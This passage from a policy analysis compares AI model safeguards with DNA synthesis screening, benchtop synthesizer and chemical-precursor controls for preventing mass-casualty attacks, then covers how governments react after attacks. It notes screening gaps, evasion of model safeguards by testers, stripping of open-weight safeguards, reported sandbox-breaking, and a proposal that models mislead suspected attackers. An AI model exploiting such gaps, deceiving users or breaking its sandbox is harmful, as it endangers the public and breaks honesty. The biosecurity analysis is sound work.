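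Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it too falls short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results of an exercise in which teams used the model on two research scenarios. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in the Opus 5.5 estimate. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Saving two or three weeks of desk work matters little to a group that can spend a year on a weapon, so *u* can be low even if the model makes research much faster.

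Outside readers mostly accept these judgments but distrust the method. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* concludes that the previous model also falls short. It objects, however, that the judgment may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic asked no outside body to check it. It adds that one automated test probably understated the model's ability, because by the review's estimate the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

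This evidence doesn't establish a value of *u* for late 2026. For novices seeking a known weapon, *u* is probably higher than the 1.3 from the 2025 trial, but nobody has published a laboratory trial that shows how much higher. For expert teams seeking a new weapon, the models save a lot of time but still make mistakes that would make the project fail.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who work in biosecurity think that a lack of information was never the main obstacle to biological attacks. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why such attacks are so rare. They first cited a lack of motive. A pathogen is a poor weapon for most purposes because the attacker can't aim it, time it or easily protect their own side. Someone who wants to cause harm will usually do better with a bomb,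 a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Pathogens are also difficult to produce, and few people have both the skill and the access to try.

Two of the experts estimated the number of those people in the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, with more in industry. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one late laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice a long secret project.

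The gap matters for *u*. If AI made another 1,000 people capable, a pool of 10,000 would grow by about 10 per cent, while a pool of 50 would grow roughly twentyfold. AI could therefore make the largest proportional difference where expertise is very scarce, if it can supply that expertise, though people who think expertise is very scarce often take this as a reason not to worry about AI.

In October 2026, SecureBio published a reply to the practitioners' argument about skill, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). Jia and colleagues say that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks alone. Following a whole protocol, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes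 years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse does not require it. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that thousands of students, including high-schoolers, compete each year to engineer biological systems.

The Active Site trial supports parts of both positions. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks without a teacher. The researchers had expected far fewer, since people normally learn this from a mentor. But only about one in fifteen completed all three core tasks, even with the right materials available. Jia and colleagues could answer that an attacker would pick an easier route than building a virus from its sequence.

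If inexperience with basic skills is weak protection, the overall danger is greater than the practitioners think, but the case for regulating AI is weaker. AI can't add much to a skill that 55 per cent of beginners learn in two months without it, so the argument mainly supports controls on materials. AI could add much more where expert judgment is the barrier, which is why the CB-2 threshold matters.

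If hardly anyone wants to use a pathogen, there are few attempts, and every control prevents fewer deaths. The ratio of deaths prevented by an AI rule to deaths prevented by screening stays the same unless AI changes who makes the attempt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that it will, because people who already want to kill could acquire the skill. Transformer quotes his warning that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Skill alone evidently does not create the wish to kill, since the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology doctorates a year with almost no attacks.

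### What safeguards can and cannot deny

In mid-2025, safeguards seem to have kept very little from novices. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Taken at face value, this puts *e* at around 0.1 or below for those models. But the participants were answering test questions, not asking for help with a weapon, so the models might have refused a real attacker more often.

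Some developers have since become much stricter. Anthropic now offers one underlying model in two versions, Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look just like ordinary research and skilled attackers know how to exploit this. The blocks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut them by about 85 per cent, but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still refuses most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic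 says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

Safeguards like these probably stop a typical novice from getting weapons help from that model, but they are less reliable against experts. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on Fable 5. So *e* differs between attackers and is likely lowest for the well-resourced groups that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could help significantly. An average *e* would then overstate what an AI rule achieves against the most dangerous attackers.

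Zhang and colleagues suggest that models give suspected attackers plausible wrong answers instead of refusing to help. An attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who is misled could waste months of work. But the model would also mislead any honest scientist wrongly flagged as an attacker, and an error in a vaccine laboratory could be dangerous.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for an AI rule. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model that the company released in November. As supplied, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over several categories of harm. Those refusals may contribute almost nothing to *e* against an attacker who can remove the safeguards or find a copy that someone else has altered.

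Safeguards on a closed model can reduce an attacker's chances only to what they would be with the best model available without safeguards. If the closed model would multiply an attacker's chances by 10 and a downloadable one by 8, perfect safeguards on the closed model would prevent a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If no downloadable model improved the attacker's chances, the same safeguards would prevent nine-tenths.

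Biological design tools, which predict or generate proteins and genetic sequences, are another gap. Most are open source and have no guardrails, according to Transformer, but they are hard to use. The article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a familiar protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and struggled to understand the entry. A novice would need a chatbot or an AI agent to operate such tools, so safeguards on chatbots can keep novices from using them as long as the weights of good assistants are not public.

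### The case for controlling models

There is still a strong argument for intervening at AI models, partly because only a few companies build the best ones. All the models in the Active Site trial came from three developers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a vetted laboratory gets more access to the same model than the public does. If investigators found that an attacker had relied on a certain kind of help from AI models, a few companies could restrict it within days. A rule on DNA suppliers or chemical sellers would take much longer to reach every shop and factory.

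AI developers also keep central records, which may include months of a user's conversations about grievances, targets and purchases, whereas a DNA supplier sees only an order. A developer could therefore recognise a plot before the attackers bought anything. The formula for the AI rule omits this benefit because it counts only the help that safeguards deny. Even if a model answered every question, the company's report of the user could lead to an arrest if the police acted in time. OpenAI made no such report before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A duty to report might therefore save more lives than a stricter filter, but with a considerable loss of privacy. It would not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

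The third advantage is that one set of safeguards and one reporting system can cover all the kinds of attack that AI makes easier to plan. Olvera notes that these include bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, told Transformer that help with choosing crowded places might be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a pathogen. The benefit per attack may be small, since people have long managed to plan bombings and shootings without AI and *u* for them is probably close to 1. But such attacks are far more common than biological ones, so even a small reduction in them could prevent a meaningful number of deaths.

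How long these advantages last depends on how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. If they match a dangerous capability a year after closed models acquire it, safeguards on the closed models delay its spread by about a year. Governments could use that year to tighten controls on physical materials and equipment.

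## Controls on synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment and precursors

Governments control the physical materials that a chatbot cannot supply, but the evidence on how well these controls work is uneven. Economists have measured what happened when the United States cut off the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, according to IFP, so researchers cannot measure the effect of DNA screening in the same way and have to rely on tests.

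### How suppliers screen an order

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence, a string of letters that stand for the molecule's units (nucleotides). The supplier's software compares the string with databases of pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, called a *sequence of concern*, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack explains this investigation in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, drawing on experience at a company that sells DNA.

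IFP points to free tools that can compare thousands of letters of DNA per second with a database of dangerous sequences. Deciding what belongs in that database is harder. About 1,400 known microbes cause human disease, but only a small fraction of them threaten public health, agriculture or national security, and dangerous microbes share many sequences with harmless ones. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that suppliers' checks raised no alarm about the horsepox order in 2017 because they flagged only sequences that overlapped with a list of regulated pathogens and toxins. A voluntary consortium has since classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. As of June 2026, no government had issued a standard that detailed, so suppliers could truthfully say that they screened orders even if their checks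 were lax.

A sequence check also can't show whether a customer is a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic Ebola virus to test treatments faster, and an attacker might order much the same DNA. Suppliers therefore check customers too. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent guidance from several bodies agrees that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, confirm that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

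Most of the cost of screening DNA orders comes from checking the customer. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so human review adds 7 to 20 per cent to the price and AI-assisted review adds less than 2 per cent. Suppliers that skip the check can undercut those that do it, which is why some suppliers, unusually for an industry, want the government to regulate them.

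Suppliers can report flagged orders to the police and keep records of the rest. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so if an attacker spreads purchases across several companies, someone has to combine their records to notice. Work on a shared clearinghouse for this has begun, but IFP says much remains to be done. Detecting a suspicious combination within a single order is easier. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* describes a program from Ben-Gurion University in Israel that examines an order as a whole. It caught every disguised toxin in the researchers' test set with no false alarms.

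### How well screening works in tests

Two tests give very different impressions of screening, because one tested the software and the other tested the suppliers.

The software test was the Microsoft-led study of AI-disguised proteins mentioned earlier, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, all on a computer. They ran the variants through four screening programs, which missed many of them. After the patch, the programs caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their original function.

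The remaining 3 per cent is a share of designs, so it doesn't mean that 3 per cent of attackers would succeed. An attacker would need a design that both evades the screening software and works, and Wittmann and colleagues did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. But the patch covers only the design tools they tested. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that the software therefore needs regular updates and a budget to pay for them.

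Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 DNA suppliers by placing disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them shipped DNA. A supplier could fairly object that the pieces were legal to sell and harmless on their own, and that the buyers were researchers with no hostile intent. Specialists have disputed the methods of published supplier tests, but IFP says several unpublished studies involving industry and government support the general finding that screening is inadequate. IFP's authors also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to a shared office without being asked any questions.

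The worked example above assumed that a screening supplier stops a malicious order 90 per cent of the time (*d* = 0.9). The *Science* study suggests that good software can achieve this rate. The MIT test suggests that the industry as a whole stops about 5 per cent of orders (2 of 38) from a buyer who takes some care. If that figure replaces *q* × *d* and *n* stays at 0.7, screening prevents about 4 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 20 per cent for the AI rule even with modest uplift.

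So screening might work better than an AI rule if a law brought it about, even if the screening that existed when MIT ran its test did not. The 5 per cent is probably too low for a careless attacker, who would not disguise an order. But a government can't claim the 50 per cent cut from the worked example unless it requires suppliers to screen orders and tests whether they do it well.

### The American policy of November 2026

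On 5 November 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy for screening synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes the main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
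- To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The supplier's screening program must pass verification by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to trick suppliers and their software.
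- Violators can lose their funding immediately and their eligibility for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. False statements about compliance can bring penalties under the law against defrauding the government.

The policy comes into force in stages and applies in full from October 2027.

The 50-nucleotide threshold is strict, given that the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 nucleotides. The Biden administration's 2024 framework, which built on the 2023 executive order on AI, started at 200 nucleotides and would have moved to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework, but they took 18 months, so the stricter threshold will take effect up to a year later than planned.

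Verification is the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, under which suppliers only attested that they screened. IFP says later tests found that some suppliers who attested did not screen well enough. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's reporting on the policy.

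The policy's biggest weakness is that privately funded buyers can ignore it. *A risk-based framework* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure understates the problem, because a group planning a mass killing is unlikely to have a federal research grant. The policy does cover a malicious scientist at a federally funded university, but it affects a group without a grant only if the group's supplier decides to screen everyone. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may do so, but that those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. In the unscreened-order case, the group's purchase would still be legal after October 2027.

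The policy may even help an attacker choose a supplier. To obey NSTM-6, a university must know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker might find out the same way. Uncertified suppliers may still screen, so the information would be imperfect. But it would move *q*, the chance that an attacker's order reaches a supplier that screens, towards the lower value in the worked example. A law requiring every supplier to screen would avoid this problem.

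Esvelt welcomes the policy as a start but thinks some of its key wording is vague. One objection is that orders below 50 nucleotides need no screening, which an attacker could exploit. Another is that only federally funded researchers have to comply, though Esvelt hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Esvelt also expects it to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

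Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is more worried about what screening can't cover. The policy applies only in the United States, and scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but is only one tool among many, and she would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Even if screening is the best place to stop an engineered virus, an extra dollar might save more lives if spent on hospitals, because they also treat victims of attacks that screening could not have stopped.

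Underfunding NIST could by itself undo much of this, because the system would return to something like self-attestation. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the agency will get enough for the work it has to do in a short time.

### Bills in Congress and measures abroad

NSTM-6 is also an executive policy, which a later president can revise. Only legislation would both last and bind privately funded buyers. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from AI executives and scientists, called for mandatory screening, but Congress has not passed a law requiring it.

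| Measure | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 (US Senate) | Directs the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers | Introduced January 2026; still a bill in November |
| H.R. 10197 (US House) | Narrower bipartisan bill on screening | Still a bill in November 2026 |
| AB 1864 (California) | Seeks similar requirements within the state | Introduced February 2026 |
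| United Kingdom | Guidance on checking sequences and customers | Published October 2024; voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Would require screening by all who make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Would require screening and have regulators work out the details | Stalled in the first half of 2026 |

The Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the House bill as narrower. NTI wants sponsors to merge the bills into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. It is aiming for early in the next Congress,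 which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe screening measures outside the United States as of the first half of that year. The European proposal has the harshest penalties, up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. New Zealand's bill stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. The British government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025, but its existing guidance has no enforcement comparable to the American funding rule. China and India have large markets and no national screening policy, although big Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

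### Is synthetic DNA the best chokepoint, and must 80 per cent of suppliers screen?

IFP claims that synthetic DNA is "the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain" and that roughly 80 per cent of suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully.

The claim that synthetic DNA is a chokepoint is well reasoned. An attacker who can't buy laboratory broth can make it from ingredients sold to bodybuilders, but can't make accurate gene-length DNA at home. Only about 200 companies worldwide sell it. IFP's comparison of DNA with other points of intervention was also unusually broad.

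But the comparison concerned engineered pandemic pathogens, and the claim is weaker outside that category. IFP rates live pathogens about as important, and an attacker who has one may not need synthetic DNA. Screening will also have to cover more companies as scientists get better at joining short pieces of DNA, because makers of short pieces may outnumber makers of gene-length DNA by five to one. IFP's claim is therefore plausible for engineered viruses today, but it doesn't show that screening is the best control against biological attacks in general.

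The 80 per cent figure is a target, and IFP explains in a note that "nothing magical happens at that exact threshold". It comes from a model whose probabilities rest on judgement. IFP counts companies rather than capacity, which makes more sense because an attacker can pick a small supplier as easily as a large one. If IFP counted capacity, the industry would have met the target years ago. In 2017, the industry consortium estimated that its members, who screen, had about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity.

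How well screening laws work depends heavily on China, which has 33 per cent of the companies that supply gene-length DNA, by IFP's figures. The United States has 25 per cent and the EU 11 per cent. The table below assumes that suppliers screen only where a law requires it, that screening catches 90 per cent of malicious orders, and that attackers choose suppliers at random worldwide. The last column also assumes that each time a supplier reports an attacker, police have a 50 per cent chance of stopping them.

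| Where screening is mandatory | Share of suppliers | Attackers stopped, one try | Stopped, three tries | Stopped, three tries, with reports to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 23% | 1% | 13% |
| United States and EU | 36% | 32% | 3% | 20% |
| United States, EU and China | 69% | 62% | 24% | 47% |
| IFP's target | 80% | 72% | 37% | 58% |

IFP is right that patchy screening achieves almost nothing against a persistent attacker if there is no reporting. With reporting, every increase in coverage helps, and coverage doesn't have to reach a threshold before screening works. A government that can't reach 80 per cent coverage should therefore still use screening and make sure that someone acts on the reports.

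Gammack and ChinaTalk are more pessimistic, warning that a single lax supplier can defeat screening for everyone. That is true only if attackers can find the lax supplier before a careful one reports them.

Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic about what the United States can do alone. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to meet American rules. They think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason. But far fewer than half of suppliers may handle those orders, and an attacker would look for the companies that stay out of the American market.

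### Benchtop synthesizers and other equipment

DNA suppliers can't screen what a laboratory makes on its own benchtop synthesizer. Chemical synthesizers have existed since the 1980s and produced pieces of about 50 nucleotides. Newer machines use enzymes and can reach about 120, according to the Arms Control Association, which expects the length to keep rising. Users still have to join many pieces to make a gene. For now, these machines are a much smaller gap in screening than the suppliers that don't screen, but they could become the larger one.

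NSTM-6 requires new synthesizers sold to federally funded laboratories to run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is stricter than checking the buyer once, since a legitimate laboratory may later employ a malicious person or sell the machine.

The policy does not cover machines already sold, though it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. Gronvall worries that many older machines remain open to misuse. Resale makes this worse, because a second-hand buyer never goes through the manufacturer's customer check. The Arms Control Association wants owners to report every sale or transfer to a government agency. Few machines are in use so far, and IFP argues that building in controls now is far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. That is a strong argument for acting early, but IFP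 says nobody in the world works full-time on securing these machines.

Export licensing is the older way to control equipment. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among more than 40 governments, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members keep common lists of sensitive chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and each requires its companies to get a licence before exporting anything on them. The lists include large fermenters and freeze-dryers, which makers of vaccines and food also use.

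The Australia Group's export control list includes DNA synthesizers and assemblers, but only those that can make pieces longer than 1,500 nucleotides. A machine that makes pieces of 120 nucleotides is not covered. The control covers the most capable equipment but leaves out much of what a small laboratory would buy. Some manufacturers have also reported unknowingly breaking the export rules.

Export controls do not cover sales within a country. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, whose export law covers synthetic DNA from listed pathogens but whose law on domestic use and transfer lists only natural pathogens. Export licensing makes sense against a foreign weapons programme that needs to import machinery, but it is much less useful against a few people living in the country that makes it.

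Controls on ordinary laboratory equipment, such as pipettes and incubators, would work even less well, because orders for it reveal little about the buyer's plans. Restrictions would burden many students and hospitals and inconvenience very few attackers.

### Chemical weapons and their precursors

These DNA controls don't matter for nerve agents. The main international control on chemical weapons is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member countries. It forbids the use of *any* toxic chemical as a weapon. For inspections and trade, it also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

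| Schedule | Chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close precursors with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, and only for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited industrial uses | Plants must declare amounts above limits that range from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year; members may not trade them with non-members |
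| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

These limits make sense for detecting a government that wants an arsenal, but they are far too high to detect a small group, which might need only kilograms. A plant could make 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year without declaring it, and a thief could take enough for a small attack from a plant that does declare without affecting its declaration. Some poisons that could be used as weapons are not on the schedules. Chlorine, which armies used in the First World War, is too common in water treatment and manufacturing to be listed.

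National laws are the main control on small groups seeking chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make chemical weapons a crime at home, and many countries also license buyers of precursors or ask sellers to report suspicious purchases. Precursor sellers face much the same problem as DNA suppliers, but they can learn less from the product ordered. A DNA sequence can show that a customer is ordering part of smallpox, while a drum of an industrial chemical looks the same whether the customer makes pesticides or weapons. Precursor sellers therefore have to rely mostly on checking the customer.

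### What happened when governments controlled methamphetamine precursors

Chemical attacks are too rare to show whether precursor controls prevent them. Illegal drugs provide better data because thousands of people regularly make and buy them. Methamphetamine is the most useful case. Its makers long depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold medicines.

In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine nationwide. Few drug policies have had such a large and fast effect. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, and admissions for drug treatment fell by 35 per cent.

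The intervention's effects were temporary. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions were close to their old levels within 18 months. If hospital admissions rose back at a steady rate, the intervention prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months.

Later controls on retail sales had less effect. In the mid-2000s, American states and then the federal government moved cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but found little change in the drug's price, purity or number of users. The laws mostly closed small home laboratories, and larger producers, many of them in Mexico, kept supplying the market.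 When Mexico also restricted pseudoephedrine, producers switched to a different starting chemical. By the late 2010s, nearly all the methamphetamine the DEA analysed was made this way, and it was more than 90 per cent pure.

Closing two suppliers that served most of the market worked far better than inconveniencing millions of shoppers, which supports the idea of targeting a chokepoint. Both measures also led to substitution. A control can achieve its immediate aim, such as reducing the number of home laboratories, and still have almost no effect on the harm.

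Controls on weapons precursors could stay effective for longer than controls on drug precursors. Drug producers recover quickly because anyone who finds a new source of precursors can profit from thousands of customers, but few suppliers would find it worthwhile to build a new supply chain for one terrorist group. A delay of even four months might also give the police time to find the group, whereas drug producers can wait for supplies to recover.

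However, an attacker needs to succeed only once. Even at the low point in 1995, plenty of methamphetamine was still reaching users. Removing half of a chemical from the market would be a major success in drug control, but a group that needs one small batch could use the other half. The methamphetamine evidence therefore supports precursor controls mainly when a chemical has few suppliers and no easy substitute, and sellers report suspicious buyers.

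### Which control suits which attack

No single physical control covers every route to a mass killing. The right one depends mostly on the weapon.

| Attack | Best of these controls | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A known virus built from its published sequence | Synthesis screening, with benchtop controls as a backup | Suppliers that don't screen; older machines |
| A new pathogen designed with AI | Synthesis screening that predicts what a sequence does | Lists of known pathogens may miss it |
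| A natural pathogen that someone modifies | Synthesis screening, in part | The attacker may need little or no ordered DNA |
| A natural or stolen pathogen, unmodified | None | Depends on pathogen permits and laboratory security |
| A plant toxin such as ricin | None in practice | Ricin is in Schedule 1, but the plant grows widely |
| A nerve agent or similar weapon | Precursor controls | The treaty's limits are too high to catch small groups |
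| Chlorine or another common industrial chemical | None of the schedules | Depends on security at plants and in transport |
| A home-made bomb | Rules on explosive precursors, such as ammonium nitrate | Many possible ingredients |
| A shooting or vehicle attack | None | Depends on other laws and on the police |

Synthesis screening is the best of these controls against a virus that an attacker can't get in nature, such as smallpox, because nearly every way to obtain one requires synthetic DNA. Controls on benchtop synthesizers keep attackers from avoiding screening by making the DNA themselves. They have little value without screening, since an attacker who can order unchecked DNA doesn't need a machine. Export controls are most useful against foreign governments, and precursor controls against chemical weapons whose ingredients have few other uses.

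An AI rule has the greatest advantage over these controls in cases where they would do nothing. Stricter DNA screening would not prevent an attack with chlorine or a truck, so adopting it because a chatbot helped someone plan one would be the same kind of mistake as regulating chatbots after an attack that only a DNA supplier could have stopped.

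## Why governments choose visible measures after an attack

Working out which control suits an attack takes time, and governments often act before anyone has done it. Political scientists and legal scholars describe a fairly regular process in which the attack draws attention, people settle on a cause, advocates link it to a proposal they had already written, and leaders adopt something voters can see. An error at any of these steps can lead a government to regulate the most noticeable technology and neglect a better control.

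### How an attack gets onto the agenda

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term *focusing event* in *After Disaster* (1997) for an event that suddenly puts a problem on the political agenda. Such events are rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do. Officials therefore have little chance to agree on a response before reporters ask for one.

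A focusing event gives attention and evidence to people who had been losing an argument. Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Events lead to less change when no group is ready to use them. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better prevention. After hurricanes, no comparable group did this, and Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

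Some groups already campaign for AI rules and others for DNA screening, so both measures would have advocates after an AI-enabled attack. But the attack would help the campaign for AI rules only if people knew that AI had played a part, and after a biological attack they might never find out. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and investigators might never find the laptop that holds the attacker's chat log.

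### How one explanation takes over

If investigators did find the chat log, many people would come to see AI as the cause, including people who had never looked at the evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how such a belief can spread. The explanation starts from the *availability heuristic*, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An *availability cascade* begins when some people voice a belief, which makes it easier for others to recall and so more plausible to them, and those people then repeat it.

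Some people join in because they know little about the subject and reasonably treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because disagreeing would make them look callous or foolish. Their silence keeps contrary evidence out of public debate, so the next person hears an even more one-sided story. Activists, companies and officials who understand this process can start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them *availability entrepreneurs*.

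Their quickest example is the crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumours of terrorism spread at once. The officials responsible apparently did not believe the rumours, but treated them as serious in public because denying them seemed reckless. A new White House commission proposed extra safeguards against terrorism 45 days after its creation. Within another month, President Clinton had signed most of them into law, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year.

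About 95 per cent of the wreckage had been recovered by 1999, and none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or missile. American investigators concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in a tank had probably exploded. Kuran and Sunstein think the new security measures may even have caused deaths by making flying slower and more expensive, since travellers who drive instead face a much higher risk of death.

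Evidence could eventually refute the belief about flight 800 because it was false. In the unscreened-order case, AI would in fact have contributed, so nobody could refute the belief that it did, and a specialist who said that the DNA supplier mattered more would seem to be making excuses for an AI company. A cascade around a real but minor cause may therefore last longer than one around an imaginary cause.

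Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases because they illustrate the theory well, so the cases can't show how often cascades lead to bad laws. They also think many such campaigns do good by drawing attention to problems the public has ignored for years. If millions of people read the same chat log and each becomes alarmed independently, that isn't a cascade. A few well-informed people who speak up early could stop a cascade, but they would have less effect on people who had each reached the same conclusion alone.

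### Why the odds matter so little

Fear also weakens the argument that a risk is small. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The main evidence is a study in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. The bad outcome was losing $20 for some people and a painful but harmless electric shock for others.

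| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

Sunstein then asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. With the plain description, students facing a risk of 1 in 100,000 would pay 2.7 times as much on average as those facing 1 in a million ($194 against $71). With the gruesome description, they would pay only 1.8 times as much ($241 against $133). That fits the theory, but the difference between the two ratios was not statistically significant. The study better supports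 a simpler claim, that people respond too weakly to changes in small probabilities. A tenfold increase in risk should have raised payments about tenfold, but payments less than tripled with either description.

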